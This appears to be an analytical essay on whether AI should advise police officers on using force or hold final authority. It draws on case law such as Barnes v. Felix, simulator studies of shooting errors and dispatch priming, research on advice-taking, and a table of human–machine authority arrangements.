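# AI as a second opinion in police use of force: advice versus final authority

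## How officers decide to use force, and where a machine could advise

Police use of force is the physical means officers use to overcome resistance or stop an attack, from a grip on the arm to a gunshot. The officer at the scene usually makes the decision, based on a few facts from a dispatcher and what he or she can see. Some writers on policing now propose that a machine should judge the same question while the officer is still deciding. The machine would offer a second opinion, which is a judgement formed independently and given to someone who still makes the decision. An advisory system can inform or recommend but cannot start or stop the use of force. A machine with final authority could settle whether officers use force without further approval.

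A single use of force usually involves several decisions, as a traffic stop in Houston, Texas, shows. On April 28, 2016, Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes, a 24-year-old Black man, over unpaid tolls, according to *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), a case summary in a journal of psychiatry and law. Barnes began to drive away, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the car. Felix twice shouted at him not to move, then fired two shots and killed him. Felix had spent two seconds on the doorsill, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule*, a commentary from Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police departments.

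Over the whole stop, Felix could shoot, use lesser force such as a stun device if he carried one, or wait beside the car and keep talking. He could also withdraw, let the car leave and look for the driver later. While the car stood still, waiting had little downside. Once Felix was on the doorsill of a moving car, staying there and stepping off were both dangerous, and few alternatives to shooting remained. Advice given only at that point would have come too late for the most important choice, whether to jump on at all.

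### The legal tests

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In Graham v. Connor (1989), the Supreme Court set the general test of objective reasonableness, under which judges ask what a reasonable officer on the scene could have done, without the benefit of hindsight. The Court listed three considerations, which Police Magazine quotes: the severity of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect is resisting or trying to flee. The Court also told judges to take into account that officers often have to make split-second decisions.

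FLETC's *Part II*, a lesson from the US Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, explains two features of this test that matter for a machine adviser. First, courts consider only the facts that the officer could reasonably have known at the time. If Officer Connor had learned the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, the record could not have helped Connor's defence. It seems to follow that a machine's warning becomes part of what the officer knew only if the officer hears it before firing. Second, the Court held that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". No formula turns the three considerations into a verdict, and a court may find both shooting and holding fire reasonable on the same facts.

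Tennessee v. Garner (1985) set a narrower rule for deadly force against someone who is running away. A Memphis officer had shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence after a burglary. The Court held that an officer may not kill to prevent an escape without probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to the officer or others. The officer should also give a warning where feasible.

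Barnes's family sued, and the courts had to decide how far back from the shooting to look. The federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, applied a "moment-of-threat" rule and considered only the two seconds on the doorsill. It found that Felix could reasonably have feared for his life in that time, and ruled for him. SCOTUSblog reports that Judge Patrick Higginbotham, who sat on the case, wrote separately to object to the rule. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in May 2025. Kagan (2025) wrote in *Barnes v. Felix* that judging reasonableness requires looking at the "totality of the circumstances". The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, quotes her as writing that a court cannot do this with "chronological blinders" on. The Court did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. But its ruling makes the minutes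 before a shot, when an officer has time to take advice, legally relevant.

International standards are stricter on paper. Under the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990), which are not a treaty, officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible. Any force must be necessary and proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. Officers may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

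A designer therefore has to decide which question the machine should answer. "Could a reasonable officer shoot here?" and "Is there any lesser means that would protect life?" can have different answers in the same scene. A system built on the American constitutional test could correctly report that shooting is lawful when one built on the UN principles would recommend stepping back. The UN question is probably more useful to the officer on the scene because it is about what to do next, while the American test was made for judging the act afterwards.

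### Four windows for advice

An encounter has four stages: before arrival, the approach or standoff, the last second, and afterwards. They differ in how much an officer can take in and how much a change of mind can still affect the outcome.

An officer has minutes before arriving, and spends much of that time driving. A machine could summarise earlier calls to the address, report that the person has a psychiatric history, or suggest where to park. The officer has not yet seen anyone and can still choose how close to get, where to take cover and whether to wait for other officers. But if a report is wrong, the officer may still rely on it at the scene. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac raise the case of Tamir Rice, in which advance word of a gun may have affected the decision to shoot.

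The approach or standoff lasts anything from seconds to hours. Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues studied the short end of that range in Milwaukee. In *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, they showed police officers filmed encounters that lasted 25 seconds on average. Officers took hold of their pistols in about 73 percent of the early trials, on average 13.8 seconds after the film began (95 percent interval 9.6 to 16.7 seconds), which left about eleven seconds of the average film. That is enough time for a short spoken sentence such as "stay behind the car door", but not for a discussion. In a real standoff with a man standing still with a knife, an officer may have many times as long.

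When a person raises a hand with something in it, an officer may have only about a second to decide whether to shoot. In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) timed this response in 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington. Each officer stood three metres from a life-size screen and carried a converted Glock pistol that recorded every trigger pull to the millisecond. After a weapon became visible, the officers took an average of 1.09 seconds to shoot armed White suspects and 1.32 seconds to shoot armed Black suspects. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a voice in the officer's ear could say two or three words in that time, and only if the machine recognised the object at once. The officer would then have to understand the words and stop a movement already under way. A light in the officer's glasses would be quicker, but the officer would have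 to divide attention between it and the suspect's hands.

Shooting times varied widely around the averages. The slowest shots came 5.43 seconds after the weapon appeared for White suspects and 9.44 seconds for Black suspects, so the decision occasionally takes several seconds rather than one. The fastest came a hundredth of a second before the suspect drew. The officers knew that a threat might come, and the researchers had told them to respond as they would in a real deadly encounter. A surprised officer may well be slower. Still, for the typical shot, spoken advice that starts when the object appears arrives too late. Only a device that physically blocked the officer's weapon could act in that time, and it would have a veto, the power to stop an action that another party has chosen.

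After firing the first shot, an officer must decide within seconds when to stop. In the Milwaukee simulator, officers who fired averaged 5.2 shots at armed suspects and 2.0 at unarmed ones. First aid, the report and the inquiry follow. A machine then has ample time to assess the footage, and although it can no longer change what happened, it can affect later encounters through training. James and colleagues proposed something close to this when they suggested scoring body-camera recordings for both the difficulty of the situation and the officer's performance.

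### What simulators show about officers' errors

A second opinion is useful only if the first is sometimes wrong, and an officer can misjudge a threat in two ways. The officer may see a threat where there is none (a false alarm), which can get the person in front of them killed, or fail to recognise a real threat (a miss), which can get the officer or a bystander killed. Advice that makes officers more cautious about using force will tend to reduce false alarms but add misses, unless it also helps them tell who is a threat.

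Field records are a poor source for counting either error, because they depend on what the officer wrote down and seldom include cases in which an officer correctly held fire. Researchers therefore use simulators, where they know in advance whether the suspect has a gun.

In the Spokane study, 80 officers worked through 1,517 filmed scenes between August 2012 and November 2013. The scenes showed domestic disturbances, vehicle stops, robberies and checks on suspicious people. James and colleagues matched the scenes with Black and White suspects for demeanour, language, distance and lighting. In 661 scenes the suspect was unarmed and produced something harmless, such as a wallet or phone. Officers shot in 56 of these (about 8.5 percent). They shot unarmed White suspects in 54 of 387 scenes (14 percent) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (1 percent). They were also about a fifth of a second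 slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones. On a test of implicit bias, 96 percent of the officers associated Black faces with weapons, but their scores did not predict their shooting.

James and colleagues attribute the pattern to officers' worry about the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person. They may be right, but weaknesses in the study make the size of the effect uncertain. Seventy-six of the 80 officers were White, and all were volunteers from one department. Each officer met at most seven harmless White suspects and five harmless Black ones. The analysis checked whether errors clustered by officer but did not model differences between individual films, so one or two White actors who happened to make gun-like gestures could account for many of the 54 errors. The article also wrongly describes officers as slightly more than three times less likely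 to shoot unarmed Black suspects, when its own counts give an odds ratio of about 22. The natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1, so James and colleagues may have reported the logarithm instead of the ratio.

The Milwaukee study was much larger, with 659 officers and roughly 19,500 trials. Officers from the department helped devise eight scenarios, including a night-time traffic stop, a shoplifter in a grocery and a man prying at a warehouse door. The researchers filmed each scenario with Black and White actors, with the suspect calm or antagonistic, and with a gun or a harmless object appearing at the end. Pleskac and colleagues found that officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White suspects, but only when the suspects behaved calmly. The scenario and the suspect's behaviour had more influence than race.

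In *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, a critical post on the Replication Index blog written with ChatGPT's help, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack puts the gap at about 1.5 times, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.0 to 2.0. He notes that the data date from 2017 and faults members of the team for playing down racial disparities in 2019 articles that did not mention those data.

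To find out where in the decision race enters, the researchers fitted a diffusion decision model, a standard mathematical account of quick choices. It represents the officer's evidence as a quantity *x* that moves between two boundaries, 0 for holding fire and *α* for shooting:

*dx = δ dt + noise*, starting from *x = βα*

The starting point *β* lies between 0 and 1, and a value above one half means the officer leans towards shooting before the object appears. The drift rate *δ* is the average speed and direction in which the evidence moves once the object is in view. If *x* reaches *α*, the officer fires. A separate constant covers the time taken to see and move. In Milwaukee the scenario and the suspect's behaviour changed *β*. The suspect's race affected *δ*, so the evidence built up differently for Black suspects once the hand was visible, but officers did not start out readier to shoot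 them.

In this model, advice given before the hand comes out can only shift the officer's starting point towards or away from shooting. To help an officer tell a phone from a pistol, a machine would have to improve the drift rate within about a second. This is an inference from the model, since no officer in the study received advice.

Pleskac and colleagues did not expect the race result, and it has its own limits. For each scenario, one Black actor and one White actor played the calm version, so the comparison rests on eight performances by Black actors and eight by White actors, however many officers watched them. The researchers accounted for this in their statistics, and the resulting interval is wide. They think differences in how suspects behaved within particular scenarios may explain part of the gap. Officers saw the same scenario more than once, although the results held when the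 team looked only at first viewings.

Chen, Fang and colleagues, in *Comparing One-Boundary and Two-Boundary Evidence Accumulation Models for Go/No-Go Processes*, tested 54 cadets in their first week at a police academy, with 40 trials each in a similar simulator. They too found more mistaken shootings of unarmed Black suspects. In their analysis, however, the cadets needed less accumulated evidence to shoot a Black suspect, so race affected their readiness to shoot rather than how the evidence built up. The difference from the Milwaukee results may be due to training or to the choice of model.

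The Spokane and Milwaukee studies found opposite results on race. They differ in city, year, films and statistical method, and neither can show which way errors run on the street. The Milwaukee result deserves somewhat more weight because the study had eight times as many officers and modelled the variation between films. Neither is strong enough evidence to justify building a correction for race into an adviser. The Milwaukee data give firmer evidence that the scenario and the suspect accounted for more of the variation in decisions to shoot (about 19 and 12 percent) than differences between officers did (about 7 percent). If that holds elsewhere, an adviser would do more good by recognising situations that mislead most officers than by singling out unreliable officers.

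There is less evidence on misses. James and colleagues reported how fast officers shot armed suspects but not how often they failed to. Tactical Science's *decision making under fire*, a newsletter summary of another simulator study, describes a scenario with a stolen truck and a hostage that fewer than one in four officers passed. In 41 percent of cases the suspect shot first, and more than 20 percent of officers hit the hostage by mistake. Not all of these failures are strictly misses, since an officer can recognise a threat and still be too slow.

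Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and found that stress can make officers expect threats and make their gaze less steady. Some errors come from "shooting before seeing", when officers fire because they expect a threat, before their eyes have settled on the object. Training in where to look made officers faster and their gaze more efficient, but had limited effect on the accuracy of experienced officers' decisions. The studies were small, with 7 to 122 participants.

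All of these experiments also simplify the decision. In most of them, the right answer is to shoot if there is a gun and hold fire if there is not. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, an earlier study with a computer shooting task, acknowledges that in the field a gun is only one factor and that officers must keep reassessing the threat. A person may be carrying a gun lawfully, or may be able to kill without one. A machine that detects pistols perfectly would therefore get a perfect score in a simulator, but its answer would not settle whether shooting was lawful.

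### Present tools and imagined advisers

The AI products that police used in 2025 and 2026 mostly handled records. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, a news survey of July 2026, describes software that searches body-camera footage, sifts case files and matches faces. Mark43 sells one tool that drafts police reports and another that summarises cases, and said that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating them. *Policing with a digital partner*, an essay by the police commander Caliento, describes other products that translate or transcribe speech or assist dispatchers. It also cites a claim by Axon, the body-camera maker, that its report-writing program Draft One had contributed to more than 100,000 reports and saved officers 2.2 million minutes, or about 22 minutes a report.

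Nearly all of this happens after an encounter. Drones and live cameras are also used before officers arrive, and The Spokesman-Review reports that Maui County approved $1.7 million for such equipment, with AI to support real-time monitoring. The nearest thing to advice during an encounter is probably the voice assistant for body cameras that Axon announced in 2025, which translates and answers questions about department policy. An officer could ask such a tool for the rule on suspects with knives. It would state the rule but not assess whether a particular suspect with a knife warrants force, so it would not give a second opinion on the officer's decision.

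Writers in police magazines have imagined AI doing more. In Police Chief Magazine's *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making* (2024), Kenneth Kushner imagines a rookie officer driving to a beach where a man covered in blood is waving a knife and screaming that he wants to kill people. Her partner, a program called P.A.I.T. (Police Artificial Intelligent Assistant), reviews the man's history with the police, uses a drone's view to suggest where to park, and gives her the latest law on force against edged weapons and veterans' tips for calming him down. She gets all this before she arrives, when she has time for it, and the program doesn't tell her whether to shoot. Later in the article, though, Kushner writes that an assistant's role could extend to "providing a decision as needed in an emergency", which would go well beyond advice.

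Caliento's own imagined assistant, iPARTNER, speaks through smart glasses and helps a young officer lift fingerprints after a burglary, a task that involves no force. Lukens addresses force directly in *Using AI to manage police officer cognitive limits*, in which a police chief explores how AI could improve officers' decisions in complex and stressful situations. These are proposals, and none of the three writers reports a trial in which officers received advice on force from a machine.

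Neither The Spokesman-Review nor Caliento names a product on the market that recommends for or against force. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the news survey covers a handful of vendors, the essay covers fewer, and neither is meant to list everything that police departments can buy or are quietly testing. The experts whom The Spokesman-Review consulted worry about systems that recommend enforcement action. AI companies reply that their products assist officers, who remain responsible for checking the output. As far as these accounts show, a machine that advises on force is still an idea, so evidence on how officers would respond to one has to come from experiments and related uses of AI.

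## What makes machine advice a second opinion

*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* describes a second opinion as a re-evaluation of one doctor's diagnosis or treatment by another, independent doctor from the same field. By analogy, machine advice on force is a second opinion if it meets three conditions: it addresses the officer's question, which is whether force is warranted against this person now; the machine forms it independently of the officer's view; and the officer still makes the decision.

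If the machine answers a different question from the officer's, the officer has to supply the missing reasoning and gets no check on it. Suppose a licensed gun owner reaches for his permit and an officer wrongly concludes that he is about to shoot. If the machine correctly reports that the man has a gun, it may strengthen the officer's wrong conclusion.

The question also has to leave room for waiting, because advice may make people less likely to choose it. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35 percent of the time without advice and about 1 percent of the time with AI advice. When money was at stake, the figure with advice rose only to 7 percent. The effect may not carry over to policing, since an officer who waits is doing more than admitting ignorance, but it is still a reason to make "wait" one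 of the machine's possible answers.

Advice is no longer independent if the adviser hears the officer's view too early. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) notes that advice improves accuracy most when advisers judge independently, and that people undermine that independence by sharing their own preliminary conclusions. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), by the same researchers, found that people asking for a numerical estimate included their own thinking between 20 and 50 percent of the time. An officer who radios "he's got a gun, do I shoot?" could influence a listening machine in the same way.

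Experts who see an opinion and have full power to overrule it often leave its errors in place. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that another radiologist or an AI system had already marked. The reviewers let stand 201 of the 394 false alarms in the first readings and missed 32 of the 52 cancers those readings had missed. They might have made some of these errors without seeing the marks, but no group reviewed unmarked images for comparison.

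Machine advice is also not independent when it relies on the same source as the officer. If a 911 caller reports a gun and both rely on that call, their agreement that there is a gun still comes from one witness.

If the machine has final authority instead of the officer, nobody at the scene can correct its mistakes. In medicine, the person who asks for a second opinion keeps the decision. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* explains that a pathologist who consults a colleague generally remains responsible for the diagnosis. But people can have final authority and still rarely overrule the advice they receive. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials depart from its assessment only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent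 of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may have been right to agree in many cases, particularly about low-risk prisoners, so the low figure does not prove that they defer blindly.

### Alerts, information, reminders and orders

A weapon detector is software that scans camera images for guns and sends an alert only when it detects one. Without an alert, an officer cannot tell whether a man's hands are empty or the camera's view is blocked. An alert can be a real second opinion on whether an object is a gun, though not on whether to use force, provided the officer has already looked at the object.

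A dispatcher's warning is information, usually a caller's account passed on by radio. It reaches officers before they have formed their own view, and it doesn't address whether force is warranted. It can still change their behavior. Gillooly (2019) writes that officers respond to high-priority calls in more cars, drive faster and arrive primed for danger. One example is the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Harvard professor, after a 911 caller reported a possible break-in. The police sergeant who responded found Gates, who had been trying to unjam his own front door.

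A reminder of policy, which Kushner's imagined assistant in Police Chief Magazine would give, is also information. It may help an officer decide, but it is not a judgement about the man with the knife. A checklist gives even less, since it only prompts the officer to consider questions such as whether there is cover or whether the man can hear. The officer has to supply the answers, and the checklist has none to compare them with, so it can't show that one is wrong.

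A voice in the officer's earpiece saying "do not fire" addresses the question of whether to shoot, and the judgement is independent if the machine has assessed the scene through its own camera. Whether the words are advice or an order depends on what happens to an officer who fires anyway. The officer keeps the decision if the department treats the words as one consideration among others, but if it disciplines anyone who disregards them, the machine has something close to a veto, even though nothing locks the gun. "Do not fire" also gives the officer no reason to weigh. "Phone in hand" takes no longer to say, and the officer can check it against what is in view, but it only identifies the object and doesn't address whether to fire.

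### Advice before and after the first judgement

Psychologists study advice with a design called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, gives an answer, receives an advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) point out in *Does More Advice Help?* that AI-assisted decisions have much the same structure, with the machine as advisor.

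When the answers are numbers, researchers measure how far the judge moves:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)*

In an example from a conference poster by Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), a judge starts at 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The judge moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. Average weights commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, so people typically give their own first answer more than twice the weight of the adviser's.

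Firing is a yes-or-no decision, so an officer can't move 30 percent of the way towards it. For choices with two options, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) adapted the design to show a machine's advice only when it contradicted the participant's first choice, after a trial with ten students in which matching advice changed nobody's decision. A police adviser built this way would give advice only when it differed from the officer's decision, so the officer would have less to attend to. But the system would have to detect that decision, perhaps from a drawn pistol, and finish its own assessment before comparing the two.

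If a machine gives its recommendation before the officer has looked at the situation, there is no first opinion for it to check. Such early advice acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust, often by too little. People who get advice later have already formed a view, which they tend to overrate.

Agudo and colleagues measured the difference between judging a case before and after seeing a machine's verdict. In their study, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements with help from a supposed AI system. In the one case where the system contradicted the evidence, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing its verdict were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the verdict first. In the two cases where the system was correct, people who saw its verdicts first did better, with 63.2 percent getting both cases right, compared with 35.1 percent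 of those who judged before seeing them.

Judging first gave only limited protection. When those participants saw the machine's wrong verdict and could revise their own, their accuracy fell to 43.2 percent, not reliably better than the other group's 34.2 percent at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong verdict. Another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, a compromise that isn't available to an officer deciding whether to fire.

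Experts who have already formed a view can be harder to persuade. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and an AI tool that flagged possible abnormalities. Radiologists who saw the flags at once accepted 71 percent of them, and those who first recorded a diagnosis accepted 65 percent. After seeing the AI's assessment, the second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. Where they had disagreed with the tool, they changed about 5 percent of their answers. For abnormalities that needed immediate care, the two groups' acceptance rates were closer, at 67 and 65 percent. This may mean high stakes weaken anchoring, although with 19 participants the estimate is rough.

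*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found that people who received sensible advice before forming a view trusted it less, searched for more cues and adjusted away from it. In the experiments, people guessed ages from photographs, and some received absurd advice, for instance that a 40-year-old was 20 or 60. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, the absurd advice misled people more when it came first. People who guessed before seeing any advice were the most accurate, but those who saw advice first were still more accurate than those who got none. An officer with a second to act has no time to search for more cues, so early advice would probably influence the officer more than it influenced people in these experiments.

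Together, the studies suggest that advice, right or wrong, influences people more when they receive it before forming their own judgment. Whether that helps depends on how often the machine is right when the officer would be wrong.

### The dispatch-priming experiment

The most direct evidence on how early warnings affect police officers comes from a study of dispatching. The criminologist Paul Taylor, a former police officer and sheriff's deputy, put 306 active officers from 18 agencies through a firearms simulator. Most were men on patrol duty, with an average of 11 years in the job. The fullest account of the design is Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, reprinted from Force Science, a training organisation where Taylor was an instructor.

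Each officer stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard a radio call about a possible trespass. A white man whom the caller did not recognise was walking around a house and looking in at the windows. About 100 officers heard nothing more. The rest were randomly given one of two updates on the way. Half heard that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and the other half heard that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone".

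The screen then showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand. About half the officers saw him point a phone at them as if to film, and the others saw him point a handgun. Taylor counted any shot at the man with the phone as an error.

*Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from the University of Colorado Denver, reports that 28 percent of officers who had heard only the basic call shot the man with the phone. The rate was 62 percent among officers who had heard that he appeared to hold a gun and 6 percent among those who had heard about a phone.

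Each of these percentages comes from only about 50 officers. By a rough calculation, the true gap between the gun message and the basic call could be anywhere from 16 to 52 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The film was also hard, because a man who whips a phone out of his pocket and points it looks more like a gunman than most people with phones do. By comparison, officers in the Spokane simulator shot only 8.5 percent of unarmed suspects. All the officers here saw the same short scene, so the rates are a poor guide to how often such errors happen on patrol.

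Every officer who faced the handgun fired, whatever the message, so the experiment could not show whether a correct gun warning prevents misses. Taylor noticed that officers who had expected a phone fired much later at the man with the gun, but Police1 describes this as an informal observation and gives no times.

The officers seemed unaware of the influence. Taylor told the Inlander, a newspaper in Spokane, that they often gave the movement of the hand as the reason for their decision, and that none mentioned the dispatcher. He thinks their expectations shaped how they interpreted the movement. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, by Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, used the same kind of model as the Milwaukee study. In this kind of model, a gun warning would move the officer's starting point towards firing.

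### From a dispatcher to a machine

A machine that sent "possible gun" to officers on their way would affect them in the same way. Suppose it sent either "gun" or "phone" about men who held phones, and officers reacted as they did in Taylor's film. If it were right with probability *p*, the rate of mistaken shootings would be 6*p* + 62(1 − *p*) percent. This is lower than the 28 percent for officers without an update only if *p* is above about 61 percent. A machine that could only warn of guns would add mistaken shootings of unarmed men and prevent none, unless officers learned to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. Its benefits would have to come from officers taking safer positions or responding faster to armed people, which Taylor did not measure.

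Officers might believe a machine more or less than they would a dispatcher. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, people classified film reviews with an AI's recommendation and a second opinion. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from other people or from another AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports similar updating whether identical advice was labelled as human or AI. Sossavi and colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI rather than from a colleague.

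Something other than distrust of machines may explain the radiologists' behaviour, because in half the cases they didn't know who had made the first reading. Some of the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. The reviewers corrected 63 percent of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those about harmless masses. A weapon detector may likewise make some mistakes that an officer would notice at once and others that look convincing.

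Taylor's officers also heard a single message from a source they had no reason to doubt. Officers who used a machine regularly would experience its errors, and might come to discount its warnings or stop checking them. A machine could also correct a warning while officers were on the way, if a drone camera showed that the supposed gun was a phone. So the 62 percent should not serve as a forecast for AI warnings. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because an expectation created by a person or a machine can affect how officers interpret an ambiguous movement.

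### Limits of the medical comparison

Second opinions often change medical decisions. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* cites studies in which between 20 and 60 percent of patients received a different treatment afterwards. But patients mostly seek a second opinion when the first doctor has found no explanation or the treatment has not worked. A machine that advised on every police encounter would also cover many cases that the officer had right.

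Doctors have time to reconsider. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study spent about three minutes on each X-ray and said complex cases at work took 10 to 20 minutes. Time pressure seems to weaken people's review of AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants relied more on the AI's estimate when they had to hurry. An officer facing a raised hand has far less time than either group.

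Another doctor can also look for more evidence. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, specialists reviewed 120 cancer cases and made important changes to the diagnosis in 13, five of them after re-reading scans from another hospital. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* modelled an arrangement in which a third pathologist settles a disagreement between two others about a skin biopsy. An officer who disagrees with a machine usually has no third opinion available. Asking the suspect a question or moving to see his other hand may produce better evidence, but either can expose the officer to being shot.

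Doctors' second opinions are not always fully independent. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, which found that doctors giving second opinions avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring colleagues. A machine has no such relationship with the officer, so it might do better than a doctor on this point.

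The largest difference from medicine is how much can be undone. A doctor can often stop a drug or repeat a test, and putting off a planned operation for another opinion usually does little harm. An officer can't take back a shot, and holding fire can be just as final if the suspect is about to shoot. "When in doubt, wait" is therefore a less reliable rule for an officer than for a surgeon. It works best when the delay endangers nobody, as when a man with a knife is alone in a locked room. Officers can then call a negotiator, get another camera angle and change their minds.

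## Degrees of authority between advice and final decision

A machine can take over part of a decision and leave the rest to a person. The usual way to describe this comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

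An older scheme ranked all automation on a single scale of ten levels. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, gives a version of it. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

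A single scale of authority poorly describes a machine that performs some functions almost alone and leaves another to people. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. THAAD automates much of the work of gathering information, analyzing it and choosing an action, but a person controls whether the action is carried out.

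Suppose a man stands in a driveway, holding what may be a pistol against his leg. An officer watches from behind a car door, and a neighbour is at a window behind the man. A drone could gather information by filming the man's hands. Software could analyse the film, estimate that the object is a pistol and warn that the neighbour is in the line of fire. A machine could then choose between shooting, holding fire and moving to better cover. To carry out the choice, it would need to control a weapon, or at least a lock on one.

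Some police forces already use machines to gather information. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, report that drones in Chula Vista, California, reached life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for officers on the ground. In one case, a caller reported a man waving a gun, but the drone's operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers before they arrived. The operator did the analysis in that case, but software could in principle do it.

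Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought designers could almost fully automate the gathering and analysis of information if the machine was reliable, but that a person should make the final choice when lives are at stake. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that in targeting experiments, wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information. This is reasonable advice for police use of force, but it may make automated analysis look safer than it is. In Taylor's dispatch experiment, officers told only that a man appeared to be holding a gun were more likely to shoot him when he pulled out a phone.

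The four functions describe how much work the machine does, not whose decision stands when the officer and the machine disagree. The ladder doesn't settle this either, because it has a step where a person can veto the machine but no step where the machine can veto a person. Police use of force also raises the questions of who can start force, who can stop it, and what happens if the machine fails or loses its connection.

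### Six arrangements

The table lists six arrangements, from the least machine authority to the most. The last of them comes in two forms.

| Arrangement | Who can start force | Who can stop it | If the machine or link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Officer | Officer | Officer relies on what he or she can see |
| Recommendation | Officer | Officer | Officer decides without advice |
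| Required justification for overriding | Officer | Officer | Officer decides, with no recommendation to depart from |
| Machine veto | Officer | Officer or machine | Weapon stays usable without a check, or locks, depending on the design |
| Dual consent | Officer and machine together | Either one, by refusing | No force, unless the design has a fallback |
| Machine decision, human can interrupt | Machine | Machine or human | Human may lose the power to interrupt |
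| Machine decision, no interruption | Machine | Machine | Machine stops or carries on, and nobody can correct it |

If the system only provides information, the officer in the driveway might see the words "object in right hand, probably pistol". A broken link does little harm if the officer notices it. But a frozen picture of a man standing still looks much like a live one, so the display should show how old the picture is.

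A recommendation adds a view on what to do, such as "hold fire" or "move behind the wall". In *Should police AI have discretion?*, Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, suggests a similar role for AI. He thinks it could help a decision-maker check whether a proposed action is proportionate and whether there are alternatives.

If the department requires justification, the officer can still reject the recommendation but has to give a reason. Saying the reason before firing takes a second or more, and in the driveway that delay could have the same effect as a veto. Explaining afterwards avoids the delay, but the officer knows that rejecting the advice will bring questions and that following it may bring none. The department could reduce this imbalance by asking for a reason whether the officer follows the advice or rejects it.

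If an AI can veto a shot by locking the officer's gun, the designer has to decide whether the gun locks or unlocks when the AI fails. Unlocking leaves the officer with an ordinary gun and no check, while locking leaves the officer without a working gun and lets anyone who can jam the signal disarm the police. Isaacs and colleagues list hacking and signal problems among the risks of police robots. Putting the computer inside the gun would remove the need for a radio link, but a dirty lens could still block its camera's view.

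Dual consent means that force needs approval from both the officer and the machine. If the machine always responds in time, this gives the same result as a veto, because under both arrangements a shot goes ahead only when neither the officer nor the machine blocks it. If the machine doesn't respond, the officer can fire under a veto but not under dual consent. A veto system that locks the weapon when the machine fails is therefore a form of dual consent. Either arrangement can prevent some false alarms but also cause more misses.

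Sharing the decision may also make each person less careful. Isaacs and colleagues raise this worry about robots that let several officers share a decision remotely, though they add that calmer judgment may prevail. Similarly, an officer who expects an AI system to catch mistakes could feel less responsible.

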